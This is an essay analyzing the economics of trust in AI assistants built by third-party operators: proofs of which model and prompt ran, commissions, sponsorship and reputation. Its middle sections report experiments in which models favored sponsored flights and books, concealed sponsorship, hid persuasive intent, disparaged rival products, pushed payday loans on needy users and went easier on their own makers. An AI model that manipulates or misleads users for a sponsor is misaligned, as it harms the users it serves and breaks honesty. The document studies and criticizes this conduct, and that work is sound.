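Adoption was a bigger obstacle than speed when Cai and colleagues wrote in 2025. Providers need suitable chips, software that outsiders can inspect, and published fingerprints of the right weights. In November 2026, Song still said customers of closed models couldn't verify what a provider runs. Song also notes that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. A third-party assistant may need two attestations, because the operator's server can show which prompt it sends, but only the company hosting the model can show which weights process it.

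Cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, and a provider that ran something else has practically no chance of producing a valid one.

Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, cite a system that needs almost 15 minutes to prove one pass of a mid-sized model with 13 billion weights over 2,048 tokens. They also list a much faster recent system from Attestable, which handles 53 tokens a second on one chip for a model with 31 billion weights. At that speed, proving a typical chat answer would take well under a minute.

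Other researchers save time by accepting weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measures 388 seconds for a full proof with a model with 7 billion weights. Its own scheme takes a few milliseconds but assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces when they run. Another lightweight scheme, *TensorCommitments* (2026), adds about 1% to the running time of a model with 13 billion weights.

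Song's system saves work by checking a random sample of the computation. If a share s of the steps is faulty and the checker samples k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 10% of the steps are faulty, 50 samples have a 99.5% chance of including at least one faulty step. A real system needs more samples, because a dishonest provider could secretly generate proofs until one missed the faults. Song's standard setting uses 315 samples and is designed to catch a provider that fakes at least half of the computation, so one that fakes slightly less could still pass. Catching a provider that fakes as little as a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources. Even at a lighter setting, proving one response from a very small model, with 0.6 billion weights, took seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip.

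The provider's commitment covers the hidden system prompt as well as the weights, so the translator could confirm that the prompt was the same in July as in March without reading it. An operator that added a line for a lender in the middle of tax season would have to publish a new commitment, but one that had included the line from the start would pass every check.

Publishing the prompt would let outsiders look for such a line. Anthropic does this for its own products, and it costs almost nothing. But an operator may publish one prompt and run another, so publication would work better with attestation, which shows that the assistant uses the published prompt. Attestation could then provide part of the guarantee of truth that Erlei's experiment on disclosure assumed. It would prove which instructions the model received, but not that the model followed them.

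### Proof of work and proof of need

If all of this worked, every answer from the tax assistant would come with a proof that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced it at full precision under a published prompt. The translator would know that the operator hadn't switched to a cheaper model. She still wouldn't know whether her question about a train ticket needed such an expensive model, or whether the answer was correct.

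In the student experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, sellers still undertreated many major problems when perfect verifiability was the only safeguard. Proof doesn't prevent overtreatment either, since the seller really does the work it charges for. Under the plan that adds 100% to cost, an operator could prove that every question had received 5 cents' worth of computing, but half of its customers would still have paid 10 cents for an answer they could have had for 2.

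## Assistants that serve a sponsor as well as the user

The translator could have proof of which model answered and still not know who else was paying for the answer. Her operator keeps about $12.75 of the $15 she pays each month. If an accounting firm pays $50 for each new client, one referral earns the operator almost as much as four months of her subscription. The operator then has a conflict of interest, because the recommendation that earns it the most may not be the best one for her.

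### How commissions bend advice

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model an adviser who recommends one of two products to a customer who can't judge them. The adviser privately estimates the chance, q, that product A is the better match. The sellers pay the adviser commissions of f_A and f_B when their products sell. The adviser also loses w if the customer buys the wrong product, perhaps through a fine, lost business or a bad conscience. Weighing the two, the adviser recommends A whenever q is at least

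1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2w

Suppose accounting firm A pays the tax company $50 per client and firm B pays nothing. If a subscriber discovers that she was sent to the wrong firm, she cancels, and the company loses about $150, a year's margin. If every subscriber sent to the wrong firm found out, the expected loss from a wrong recommendation, w, would be $150, and the company would recommend A whenever A had at least a one-in-three chance of being the better match. If only a third of them found out, w would fall to $50, and the company would recommend A to everybody.

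If q is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, unbiased advice directs 75% of users to the better firm. That share falls to 72% in the first case and 50% in the second, which is no better than choosing at random. The same commission therefore does far more harm when users rarely learn that the advice was bad.

If both firms paid $50, the commissions would work like equal markups. But this helps only when every good option pays the same commission. The main model doesn't cover advice to buy nothing, and nobody pays the assistant a commission for telling the translator she can manage without an accountant.

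Disclosure lowers commissions in this model. A seller that raises a hidden commission gains sales without cutting its price. If customers can see the increase, they trust the recommendation less and won't pay as much for the product, so the seller has less reason to raise the commission.

Inderst and Ottaviani warn that disclosing commissions can make the market less efficient. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay advisers higher commissions, which steer customers toward the product that is cheaper to supply. Disclosure reduces that seller's commission the most. This does harm if the adviser cares a lot about suitability, because the low-cost seller then sells too little even without disclosure. If the adviser cares little about suitability, the low-cost seller sells too much without disclosure, so disclosure helps. An operator whose users rarely notice bad advice probably resembles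 the second kind of adviser, so this objection to disclosure seems weak for AI assistants.

Commissions often pay salespeople to find customers as well as advise them. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) study this arrangement in *Misselling through Agents*. The firm has to reward sales to get salespeople to look for customers, but the reward also tempts them to recommend the product to people it doesn't suit, which economists call misselling. In Britain, financial institutions reportedly paid £12 billion in compensation after a 1994 review of private pension sales.

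The tax company would do both jobs for the accounting firm, first attracting users with a cheap assistant and then advising them. One remedy in the misselling paper is for the firm to take back the commission if the customer complains or cancels, which again requires the customer to notice the problem.

*How (not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) examines why customers don't pay advisers a flat fee. One answer is that commissions let sellers exploit customers who don't realize the advice is biased, although commissions can also arise when customers are wary. The translator may be especially unsuspecting because her subscription makes it look as if she has already paid for the advice.

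### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure helps in these models because customers draw the right conclusions from it, but real people often don't. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that people generally discount biased advice too little even when they know about the conflict of interest. Disclosure can also lead advisers to exaggerate more. Suppose an adviser inflates an estimate by $10 when the conflict is secret and by $20 after disclosing it. If the client subtracts $5 because of the disclosure, the client's error grows from $10 to $15.

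Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examine two reasons advisers exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may do so strategically, because they expect the client to discount their advice. They may also feel that disclosing the conflict gives them moral license to exaggerate.

Laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on how well disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. They say disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine because bias is often unintentional.

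Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran an experiment in which advisers with reputations to protect advised clients on the value of jars of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition protects the translator less, because she may never find out that her assistant misled her.

### Twenty-three models and a sponsored flight

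Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave when the system prompt names a sponsor. They had each model act as the assistant on a flight-booking site, with a prompt that encouraged but did not require it to favor three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend a sponsor's flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar flight on another airline for $500 to $699.

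Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the leading models at the time. The last column is a rough calculation from the midpoints of the two price ranges, which are about $750 apart.

| Model | Developer | Recommended the sponsored flight | Average extra cost of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 83% | $620 |
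| Qwen3 Next | Alibaba | 70% | $525 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 50% | $375 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 37% | $280 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 28% | $210 |

These developers have since released newer models, so the exact percentages matter less than how widely they vary. With the same prompt, an operator's choice of model could triple the sponsorship's cost to the user.

Unlike the Athens taxi drivers, the models also took the user's apparent wealth into account. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users with high-status jobs and 49% of the others. An assistant can therefore adjust how far it favors the sponsor based on what users reveal about themselves, even if sparing poorer users may seem considerate.

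In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight that wasn't sponsored. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favorably, but it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time. The models had no instructions to disclose sponsorship, and many real system prompts probably lack them too.

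One test involved users who urgently needed money, for example to pay rent or buy insulin. The system prompt instructed models to promote two payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 did so at most 1% of the time.

An honest operator can't always fix this by adding an instruction to the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's best interests, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time.

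### A request that defeats the sponsor

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests in May on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added by the user | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
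|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but the most successful request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked nearly as well without the table, so the user solved most of the problem by defining "best".

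The translator can't do this so easily when she needs an accountant, because the cheapest one may miss deductions. She could still ask for a table of fees, qualifications and any payments to the tax company. But if the operator removed a good accountant from the list before it reached the model, the model couldn't include that accountant, whatever she asked.

The baseline rates are less certain than they look, because a second AI model classified each answer. One classifier labeled 47% of the open-weight models' answers as sponsored recommendations, while another labeled 71% of the same answers that way. But the effect of the users' requests was similar with all three classifiers that Maier and colleagues tried.

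Maier and colleagues also repeated the payday-loan test. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Someone who urgently needs rent money is unlikely to ask for a comparison table, so the researchers see the model's safety training as the only available protection.

### What persuasion does to buyers

While the flight studies measured what models recommend, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or an assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored.

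The detection score in the table shows what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
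| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20%, so placing sponsored books first had little effect, with or without an assistant. Sales of sponsored books rose substantially only when the assistant was instructed to persuade. When it hid that intent, it sold somewhat fewer of them, but still far more than the search page did, and hardly anyone noticed.

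The models promoted sponsored books largely by making the alternatives look worse. They added warnings and caveats to books that weren't sponsored, or described them in a flat sentence or two. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more, but Salvi and colleagues didn't vary the tactics experimentally, so they can't be sure the tactics were the cause. A short, dull description of a rival book may be harder to recognize as advertising than gushing praise, because it looks like an honest opinion.

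Labels and a warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost zero to about 12 points. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book.

This fits the finding by Cain and colleagues that people discount biased advice too little. The models showed little sign of the other problem, exaggerating more after disclosure, because they used almost the same tactics with and without labels. They did sometimes present the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

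Disclosure worked much better in Erlei's experiment, where consumers learned whether an AI expert was selfish and could choose a different one. A "Sponsored" label doesn't give users another assistant to choose. It also marks only the sponsored product, although the bias affects everything the assistant writes, including its descriptions of unlabeled products.

### Whether satisfied buyers were harmed

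After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, depending on the condition, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions and about one point in the search condition. Most of the people who had kept a sponsored book therefore still wanted it after learning how the assistant had influenced them.

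Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence of genuine conviction. It suggests that persuasion didn't leave people with books they disliked, but it is weak evidence that they weren't harmed. People who kept their book thought it was worth more than $1, but an impartial assistant might have found them a better one. In every condition, most people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalog with an average price of $7.40. The five-point drop also means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

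The design also limited the possible harm. The books came from lists of readers' favorites, and sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was on average as good as any other. Real sponsors may pay most to promote products that wouldn't sell on merit, like the flight at twice the price. Participants also hadn't read the book yet, but a book is at least an experience good, which they could judge after reading it, whereas an accountant's work is largely a credence good.

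Participants who used an assistant reported a better experience than those who used search, but they were no more confident that the book suited them.

### Questions and connected tools

An assistant can favor a sponsor without making a dishonest recommendation. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, simulated an assistant that asks the shopper one question and passes the answer to a separate program. That program recommends a product without access to the sponsor's identity.

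In one example, an assistant wants to sell headphones B rather than headphones A. B are more comfortable, both have the same battery life, and A are much better in a third quality. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about the third quality can truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends B.

Across 40 simulated cases, a neutral question led to the sponsored product 40% of the time. Telling the model that the platform would benefit from a sale did not change this rate, but explicitly instructing it to leave out the rival's main strength raised it to 70%. An AI judge checked 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said.

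Li's simulated shoppers don't show how real people would behave, but the example shows why checking an assistant's final answers isn't enough. The tax assistant could ask whether the translator prefers evening appointments or video calls, both of which its sponsor offers, and never ask what she can afford.

Advertisements can also enter through the tools an assistant calls, without the operator's involvement. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer et al., 2026) examined 101,363 openly accessible MCP servers in November 2026 and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them (0.57%). This count is a minimum because the study couldn't examine servers that require a login.

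Only 9.3% of the ads that Pouryousef and colleagues collected had an explicit sponsored label, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination. When an ad's source could be traced, the company running the tool had usually inserted it. Even when an ad is labeled, the user sees the label only if the model includes it in its response. The researchers therefore propose a standard way of marking ads so that the assistant's software can display the label whatever the model writes.

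### Advertising in today's assistants

In May 2025, Google began showing ads to desktop users in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, according to Maier and colleagues. OpenAI added ads to ChatGPT in early 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that free users could avoid them by paying for a subscription or accepting fewer messages a day. By the end of August, OpenAI was reporting ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also extended ads to 31 European markets in August.

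OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, although it uses the conversation to choose which ads to show. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found the ads below the answer and separate from it. This arrangement is closer to the book experiment's neutral conditions than to its persuasive ones. The separation matters more because ChatGPT often words its recommendations as personal preferences. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found first-person preferences, such as "my pick", in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

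In the model by Ji and colleagues, advertising can also benefit consumers by paying for a useful service for people who would otherwise get none. But it can make the middle-priced plans worse, which lets the company charge more for the plan without ads. Limiting advertising can therefore be better for consumers than banning it or leaving it unlimited.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads. This commitment and OpenAI's separation of ads from answers each cover only the developer's own product, not an assistant that the tax company builds on the developer's model.

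### Rules that operators can't remove

Model developers set some limits on what operators can make a model do to users. Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict and adjust Claude's help but not turn Claude against users' basic interests. Whatever the system prompt contains, Claude is supposed to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere. It is also supposed to refuse to deceive them harmfully, manipulate them against their interests or help violate consumer protection law.

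OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own". The passage quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering.

In principle, rules like these could give the translator a minimum guarantee. She knows nothing about her operator, but a rule trained into the model applies to every operator that uses the model. She could benefit from the rule without reading the system prompt, trusting the operator's pledge of loyalty, or relying on a court to enforce a legal duty.

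However, the rules are vague about sponsors. An "agenda of its own" doesn't obviously include the operator's. Operators also have legitimate reasons to promote their partners, so a request to favor certain airlines doesn't clearly turn the model against the user. But a user who pays $750 extra without learning about the sponsorship could reasonably feel deceived.

The sponsorship experiments indirectly test these limits. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended the payday lenders and usually didn't recommend the expensive flight, but it rarely told users about the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders 71% of the time.

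The book experiment is less encouraging, because its operator told the models to hide their persuasion from users. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences among the five models, which included one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No developer's rules visibly protected the readers. The models may have been less likely to resist because the sponsored books were no worse than the others.

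These models were all from 2025, and Anthropic published its current constitution after releasing Claude Opus 4.5, so the results are a poor guide to how well the newest models follow the rules. They show that a published rule needs testing against realistic operator prompts, including ones that ask for something mildly unfair rather than plainly harmful.

Finke and Casper tested a related promise, that models don't favor their makers. They asked 21 models to discuss 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were gentler on their own makers than on other companies, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this. The bias could be unintentional, and it was too subtle to see in a single conversation. A user would be even less likely to spot a similar bias toward an accounting firm she had never heard of.

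Testing a model by itself doesn't show how an assistant built on it will behave. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's API almost simultaneously. On average, the two had only 12% of their displayed sources in common. A third-party assistant may differ even more from the bare model.

An operator that finds one model's rules inconvenient can switch to a more compliant model, or download an open-weight model and retrain it. The guarantee is therefore useful only to someone who knows which model is answering, and even large companies don't always disclose this. ChatGPT's website didn't identify its model to users who weren't logged in. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked the chatbot, it replied that it was GPT-5.6 Luna, which they couldn't verify.

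## Adverse selection among operators and the limits of reputation

An operator that refuses commissions and pays an accountant to check its answers has higher costs than one that does neither. If users can't tell the two apart, both have to charge about the same price, which may not cover the careful operator's costs. Akerlof (1970) used this reasoning in *The Market for "Lemons"* to show how a market can lose its good sellers even though buyers would pay for what they offer.

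### How careless operators drive out careful ones

Suppose equal numbers of three kinds of operators sell tax assistants. The table shows what each kind of service is worth to a user and what it costs the operator, in dollars a month.

| Operator | Worth to a user | Cost to the operator | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Middling | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Careless | 2 | 1 | 1 |

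Users know these figures but not which operator is which, so they will pay at most the average value, $7. Careful operators would lose $2 on every user at that price, so they leave. The average value of the remaining services is $4.50, which doesn't cover the middling operators' costs, so they leave too. Only the careless operators remain, selling a service worth $2. With one user for each kind of operator, the total gain from trade falls from $6 to $1.

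By the end, users pay at most $2 for something worth $2, so nobody is being cheated. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers lose and the honest business it drives out. Here the lost business is the whole cost, so a market full of poor tax assistants might produce few complaints.

Akerlof's own example, used cars, has an even worse outcome. The cars' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At every other price, the average car on offer is also worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold, even though each is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

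Such a collapse isn't inevitable. If careful operators could provide their service for $6.50 instead of $9, all operators would stay in the market at a price of $7.

The argument assumes that sellers know their own quality, that buyers know only the average, and that better quality costs more. The second assumption is doubtful for AI assistants, since users may overestimate the average. If users believed the average tax assistant was worth $9, careful operators could afford to stay in the market, but users would be paying $9 for services worth $7 on average.

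Many assistants are free, so their price can't fall. Their operators make money from advertising, referrals or data, and earn much the same from good answers as from bad ones as long as users keep coming back. Free assistants also make it harder for other operators to charge. If users can get a service worth $2 for nothing, they will pay at most $5 for one they expect to be worth $7. A free assistant from a large developer may be worth far more than $2, which would further reduce what users will pay for another one.

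The biggest difference from used cars is that operators choose the quality of what they sell. A car's owner can't save money by turning a good car into a lemon, but a careful operator can cut its costs from $9 to $1 per user by using a cheaper model and dismissing the accountant. At any common price, this raises its profit by $8 per user. Careful operators may therefore become careless instead of leaving the market.

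### The quality trap

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models this choice with two competing AI providers. Each can offer a basic assistant or a more reliable one, which makes fewer errors but is slower, costs more to run and has a fixed development cost. A provider that builds the reliable assistant can buy a truthful certificate of its quality, but only some users understand it. The paper says its result is "not merely a repackaged lemons result", because neither provider starts out good or bad.

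Suppose the better assistant's extra reliability is worth $10 a month to each user, its slowness costs each user $1, and it costs $3 more per user to run. It then creates a net gain of $6 per user. For simplicity, suppose also that the certificate is free and that 40% of users understand it.

Averaged over all users, the certificate makes the reliability seem worth $4, or $3 after subtracting $1 for the slowness. The provider can therefore charge $3 more than its rival and keep half the market, but the extra $3 only covers the higher running cost and leaves nothing to pay for development. As a result, neither provider builds the reliable assistant. If one did, half of users would produce a gain of $6 each, an average of $3 across the market, so society would be better off as long as development cost less than $3 per user in the market.

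The table applies the model's formulas to different levels of understanding. It assumes that the users most attached to one provider would pay up to $5 more to stay with it. Development costs are in dollars per user in the market.

| Users who understand the certificate | A provider builds the reliable assistant if development costs less than | Society gains from one reliable provider if development costs less than |
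|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | 3.00 |
| 70% | 1.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 2.40 | 4.00 |

Zhang, Li and Bao call the range between the two amounts in each row the quality trap. In this range, both providers choose low quality although one reliable provider would be better. They attribute the trap to users' limited understanding. The last row suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because part of this range remains when everybody understands the certificate. Competition forces the reliable provider to share the benefit with its users, so it can't recover the full value of its investment.

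The simplified model has only two providers, every certificate is true, and all users benefit equally from reliability. It also averages users' understanding, so a provider can't target the users who understand. In the example, a reliable provider that charged $11 and sold only to those users would earn $2.56 per user in the market, slightly more than the $2.50 it earns with the basic assistant, even if its rival kept its price at $5. A small premium market might therefore exist where the model predicts none, provided development was very cheap.

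The model also covers only a single period, so providers can't build a reputation. Zhang, Li and Bao defend this by arguing that reputations form slowly when users can't tell whether an answer was right.

### What it costs to keep a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They made the threat as strong as possible by assuming that a firm loses all its customers if it cheats one. Even then, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because they have no future profit to lose. Customers therefore have to pay a markup to keep firms honest, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

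To work out the necessary markup, let m be an operator's monthly profit per user when it is honest, and s the extra profit from cheating for a month. Let q be the chance that users discover the cheating and leave for good. The discount factor, δ, is what a dollar of next month's profit is worth to the operator today. It is below 1, and lower still if the operator might soon close.

The operator's future profits from honest service are worth δm/(1 − δ) today. Cheating for a month gains it s but puts those profits at risk with probability q. Honesty therefore pays if q × δm/(1 − δ) is at least s, which means

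m ≥ s(1 − δ)/(δq)

The same condition applies to an operator that plans to keep cheating until caught. Shapiro (1980) reaches an equivalent formula in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working paper behind a well-known 1983 article.

If an operator gains $1 a month by cheating (s = $1) and δ is 0.9, a markup of 11 cents is enough to deter cheating when users always discover it. When they discover it only 5% of the time, the markup has to be $2.22.

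In the example with three kinds of operators, a careful operator could save $8 a month per user by becoming careless. The table shows how much it would have to charge to have a reason to stay careful.

| Chance that users discover cheating in a given month | Markup needed | Price of the careful service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.89 | $9.89 |
| 50% | $1.78 | $10.78 |
| 20% | $4.44 | $13.44 |
| 5% | $17.78 | $26.78 |

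The careful service is worth only $12 to users, so it can't survive if the chance of discovery is below about 30%. Shapiro points out that a minimum quality standard reduces the markup by limiting how far a seller can cut quality. If a rule banned the careless service, a careful operator could save only $4 by cheating, and a 15% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it.

The translator's operator earns $12.75 a month from her. If δ is 0.9, a 0.9% monthly chance of discovery would deter it from switching to the cheaper model to save $1, but deterring it from misdirecting her for a $50 referral fee would take a 44% chance. Reputation may therefore prevent the operator from making small savings at her expense but not from taking large commissions. If she can learn of mistakes only through a tax audit, and one return in a hundred is audited each year, her chance of finding out is less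 than 0.1% a month, which is too low to deter even the switch to the cheaper model.

An operator has more reason to cheat when it expects to close soon. At a δ of 0.5, which might describe an operator that is running out of money, the markup needed to deter cheating is nine times as high as at 0.9. Klein and Leffler add that if everyone knows when a firm will close, no markup is high enough. The firm will cheat in its last month, so customers won't pay extra then. It therefore has no future markup to lose by cheating in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

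High markups also attract competitors. Klein and Leffler expect firms to compete for these profits by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a luxurious carpet cut to fit one store. This spending works like collateral. Operators of AI assistants who rent their models and servers by the month have less of this collateral than a store does, though money they have spent advertising their own name would count.

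### Ratings

Ratings helped customers in the field experiment on repair prices, and they can make discovery of bad advice much more likely. Even if audits revealed the operator's bad advice about laptops to only 100 of its 10,000 users, a single clear review from one of them could expose the operator.

But the other 9,900 will rate the speed and tone of the answers. If they all give five stars and the 100 give one star, the average is 4.96. A future user would learn about the mistake only by reading the bad reviews, and would then have to decide whether to believe them.

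Sellers can also influence the feedback buyers leave. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention an eBay buyer who, after a mishap, received a check for more than the purchase price and a request not to leave a negative comment. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warn that an online seller could quickly build a good reputation in order to exploit it. An operator could do this by running its assistant honestly for a year and then accepting commissions.

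### New names for old operators

Online, a firm caught cheating can often return to the same business under a new name, although Klein and Leffler assume it can't. Zhang and colleagues found that only one of the 17 shadow APIs had a valid corporate registration and that 11 ran on ready-made open-source software. A reseller that closed could therefore probably reopen under another name at little cost.

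Friedman and Resnick model how this affects cooperation. People meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a cheater who meets a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1, and two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see the past behavior attached to each name. If names are permanent, people can cooperate almost all the time, because they need to punish only those who cheated. But a cheater can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer when new names are free.

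One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat newcomers often enough that nobody gains by starting again, which is unfair to those who really are new. Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players who occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. Compared with full cooperation, the dues reduce the total payoff by about 5% if 10% of players are replaced each round, and by about 11% if 20% are.

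A new operator pays its dues by charging low prices. In Shapiro's model, newcomers must first sell at the price of the lowest quality, so a new operator offering the careful tax service would charge $1 in its first month and lose $8 per user. If users always discovered cheating, the operator would then earn a markup of 89 cents per user each month. At a δ of 0.9, those future markups are worth $8 today. A cheat would therefore gain nothing by changing names, and an honest newcomer would break even but would have to fund the initial loss.

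An alternative is to charge a fee for each new name. Friedman and Resnick object that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will shut out poorer newcomers. They prefer to let each person choose one permanent pseudonym, issued by a trusted intermediary. With the right cryptography, even the intermediary doesn't know which pseudonym belongs to whom. Operators wouldn't need that much privacy, so a model developer could check who owns each operator and give each owner a single public identifier.

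Users may find it hard to tell a real newcomer from an operator that has returned under a new name. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) describes a market in which firms that have done badly leave and some return under new names. Newcomers as a group then have the same reputation as the worst firms still in business. It is therefore sensible for cautious users to avoid unknown assistants, even though this hurts honest newcomers.

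### When fear for a reputation makes honest experts worse

Caring about reputation can encourage good service, but *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that it can also destroy the whole market. In the standard illustration, a mechanic may be honest or bad. Half of cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not which were needed.

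Suppose customers think there is a 20% chance that a mechanic is bad. If the mechanic replaces an engine, the chance rises to 33%, because bad mechanics do so twice as often as honest ones. A tune-up proves that the mechanic is honest, because bad mechanics never do them. Suppose also that customers avoid any mechanic they think is more likely to be bad than honest. A mechanic they think has a 40% chance of being bad would then lose them by replacing one more engine. If future business matters enough, even an honest mechanic in that position will do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine.

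Customers can foresee this, so they also avoid mechanics under 40% suspicion, who are useless to anyone who needs an engine. The same reasoning applies to every mechanic above 33%. Once customers avoid those mechanics, anyone above 20% has reason to refuse engine jobs, then anyone above 11%, and so on, until customers avoid even mechanics who are almost certainly honest.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify two key conditions for this result. Customers must be free to stay away, and everything the expert could do to make a visit worthwhile must risk making the expert look like a bad one.

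AI assistants could nearly meet both conditions. If users know that disloyal tax assistants always recommend an accountant, an honest operator might tell its assistant never to recommend one. The translator would then get no referral even in a year when she badly needed one. This risk is hypothetical, and most of an assistant's good answers don't look suspicious. Ely and Välimäki also find that the loss can be avoided when customers, like the expert, care about the long run. A subscriber who stays for years may fit that description better than a driver passing through town.

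### What large brands have to lose

Akerlof expected brand names to reduce the problem of hidden quality, because buyers can punish a brand by not buying from it again. As evidence, he pointed out that American chain restaurants were most common on highways between cities, where few customers were local. Someone who knows the area can usually find a better place to eat, but a traveler is safer with the chain. Most users of AI assistants, like the traveler, don't know enough to find the better option themselves.

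A large company has more future profit to lose than a small one, but it also gains more by cheating because it can cheat more users. These two effects cancel out in the formula for the markup. Size deters cheating mainly by raising the chance of discovery. Klein and Leffler note that when a larger firm's customer compares notes with other people, they are more likely to have bought from it too. Researchers and journalists also have more reason to examine ChatGPT than a tax assistant with 10,000 users.

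In the model in *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009), firms with better reputations invest more in quality if customers learn mainly from bad news, but less if they learn mainly from good news. The risk of bad news, such as reports of a data leak or a hidden commission, should therefore keep a respected brand careful, but this incentive is weaker for errors that are rarely reported, such as a missed tax deduction.

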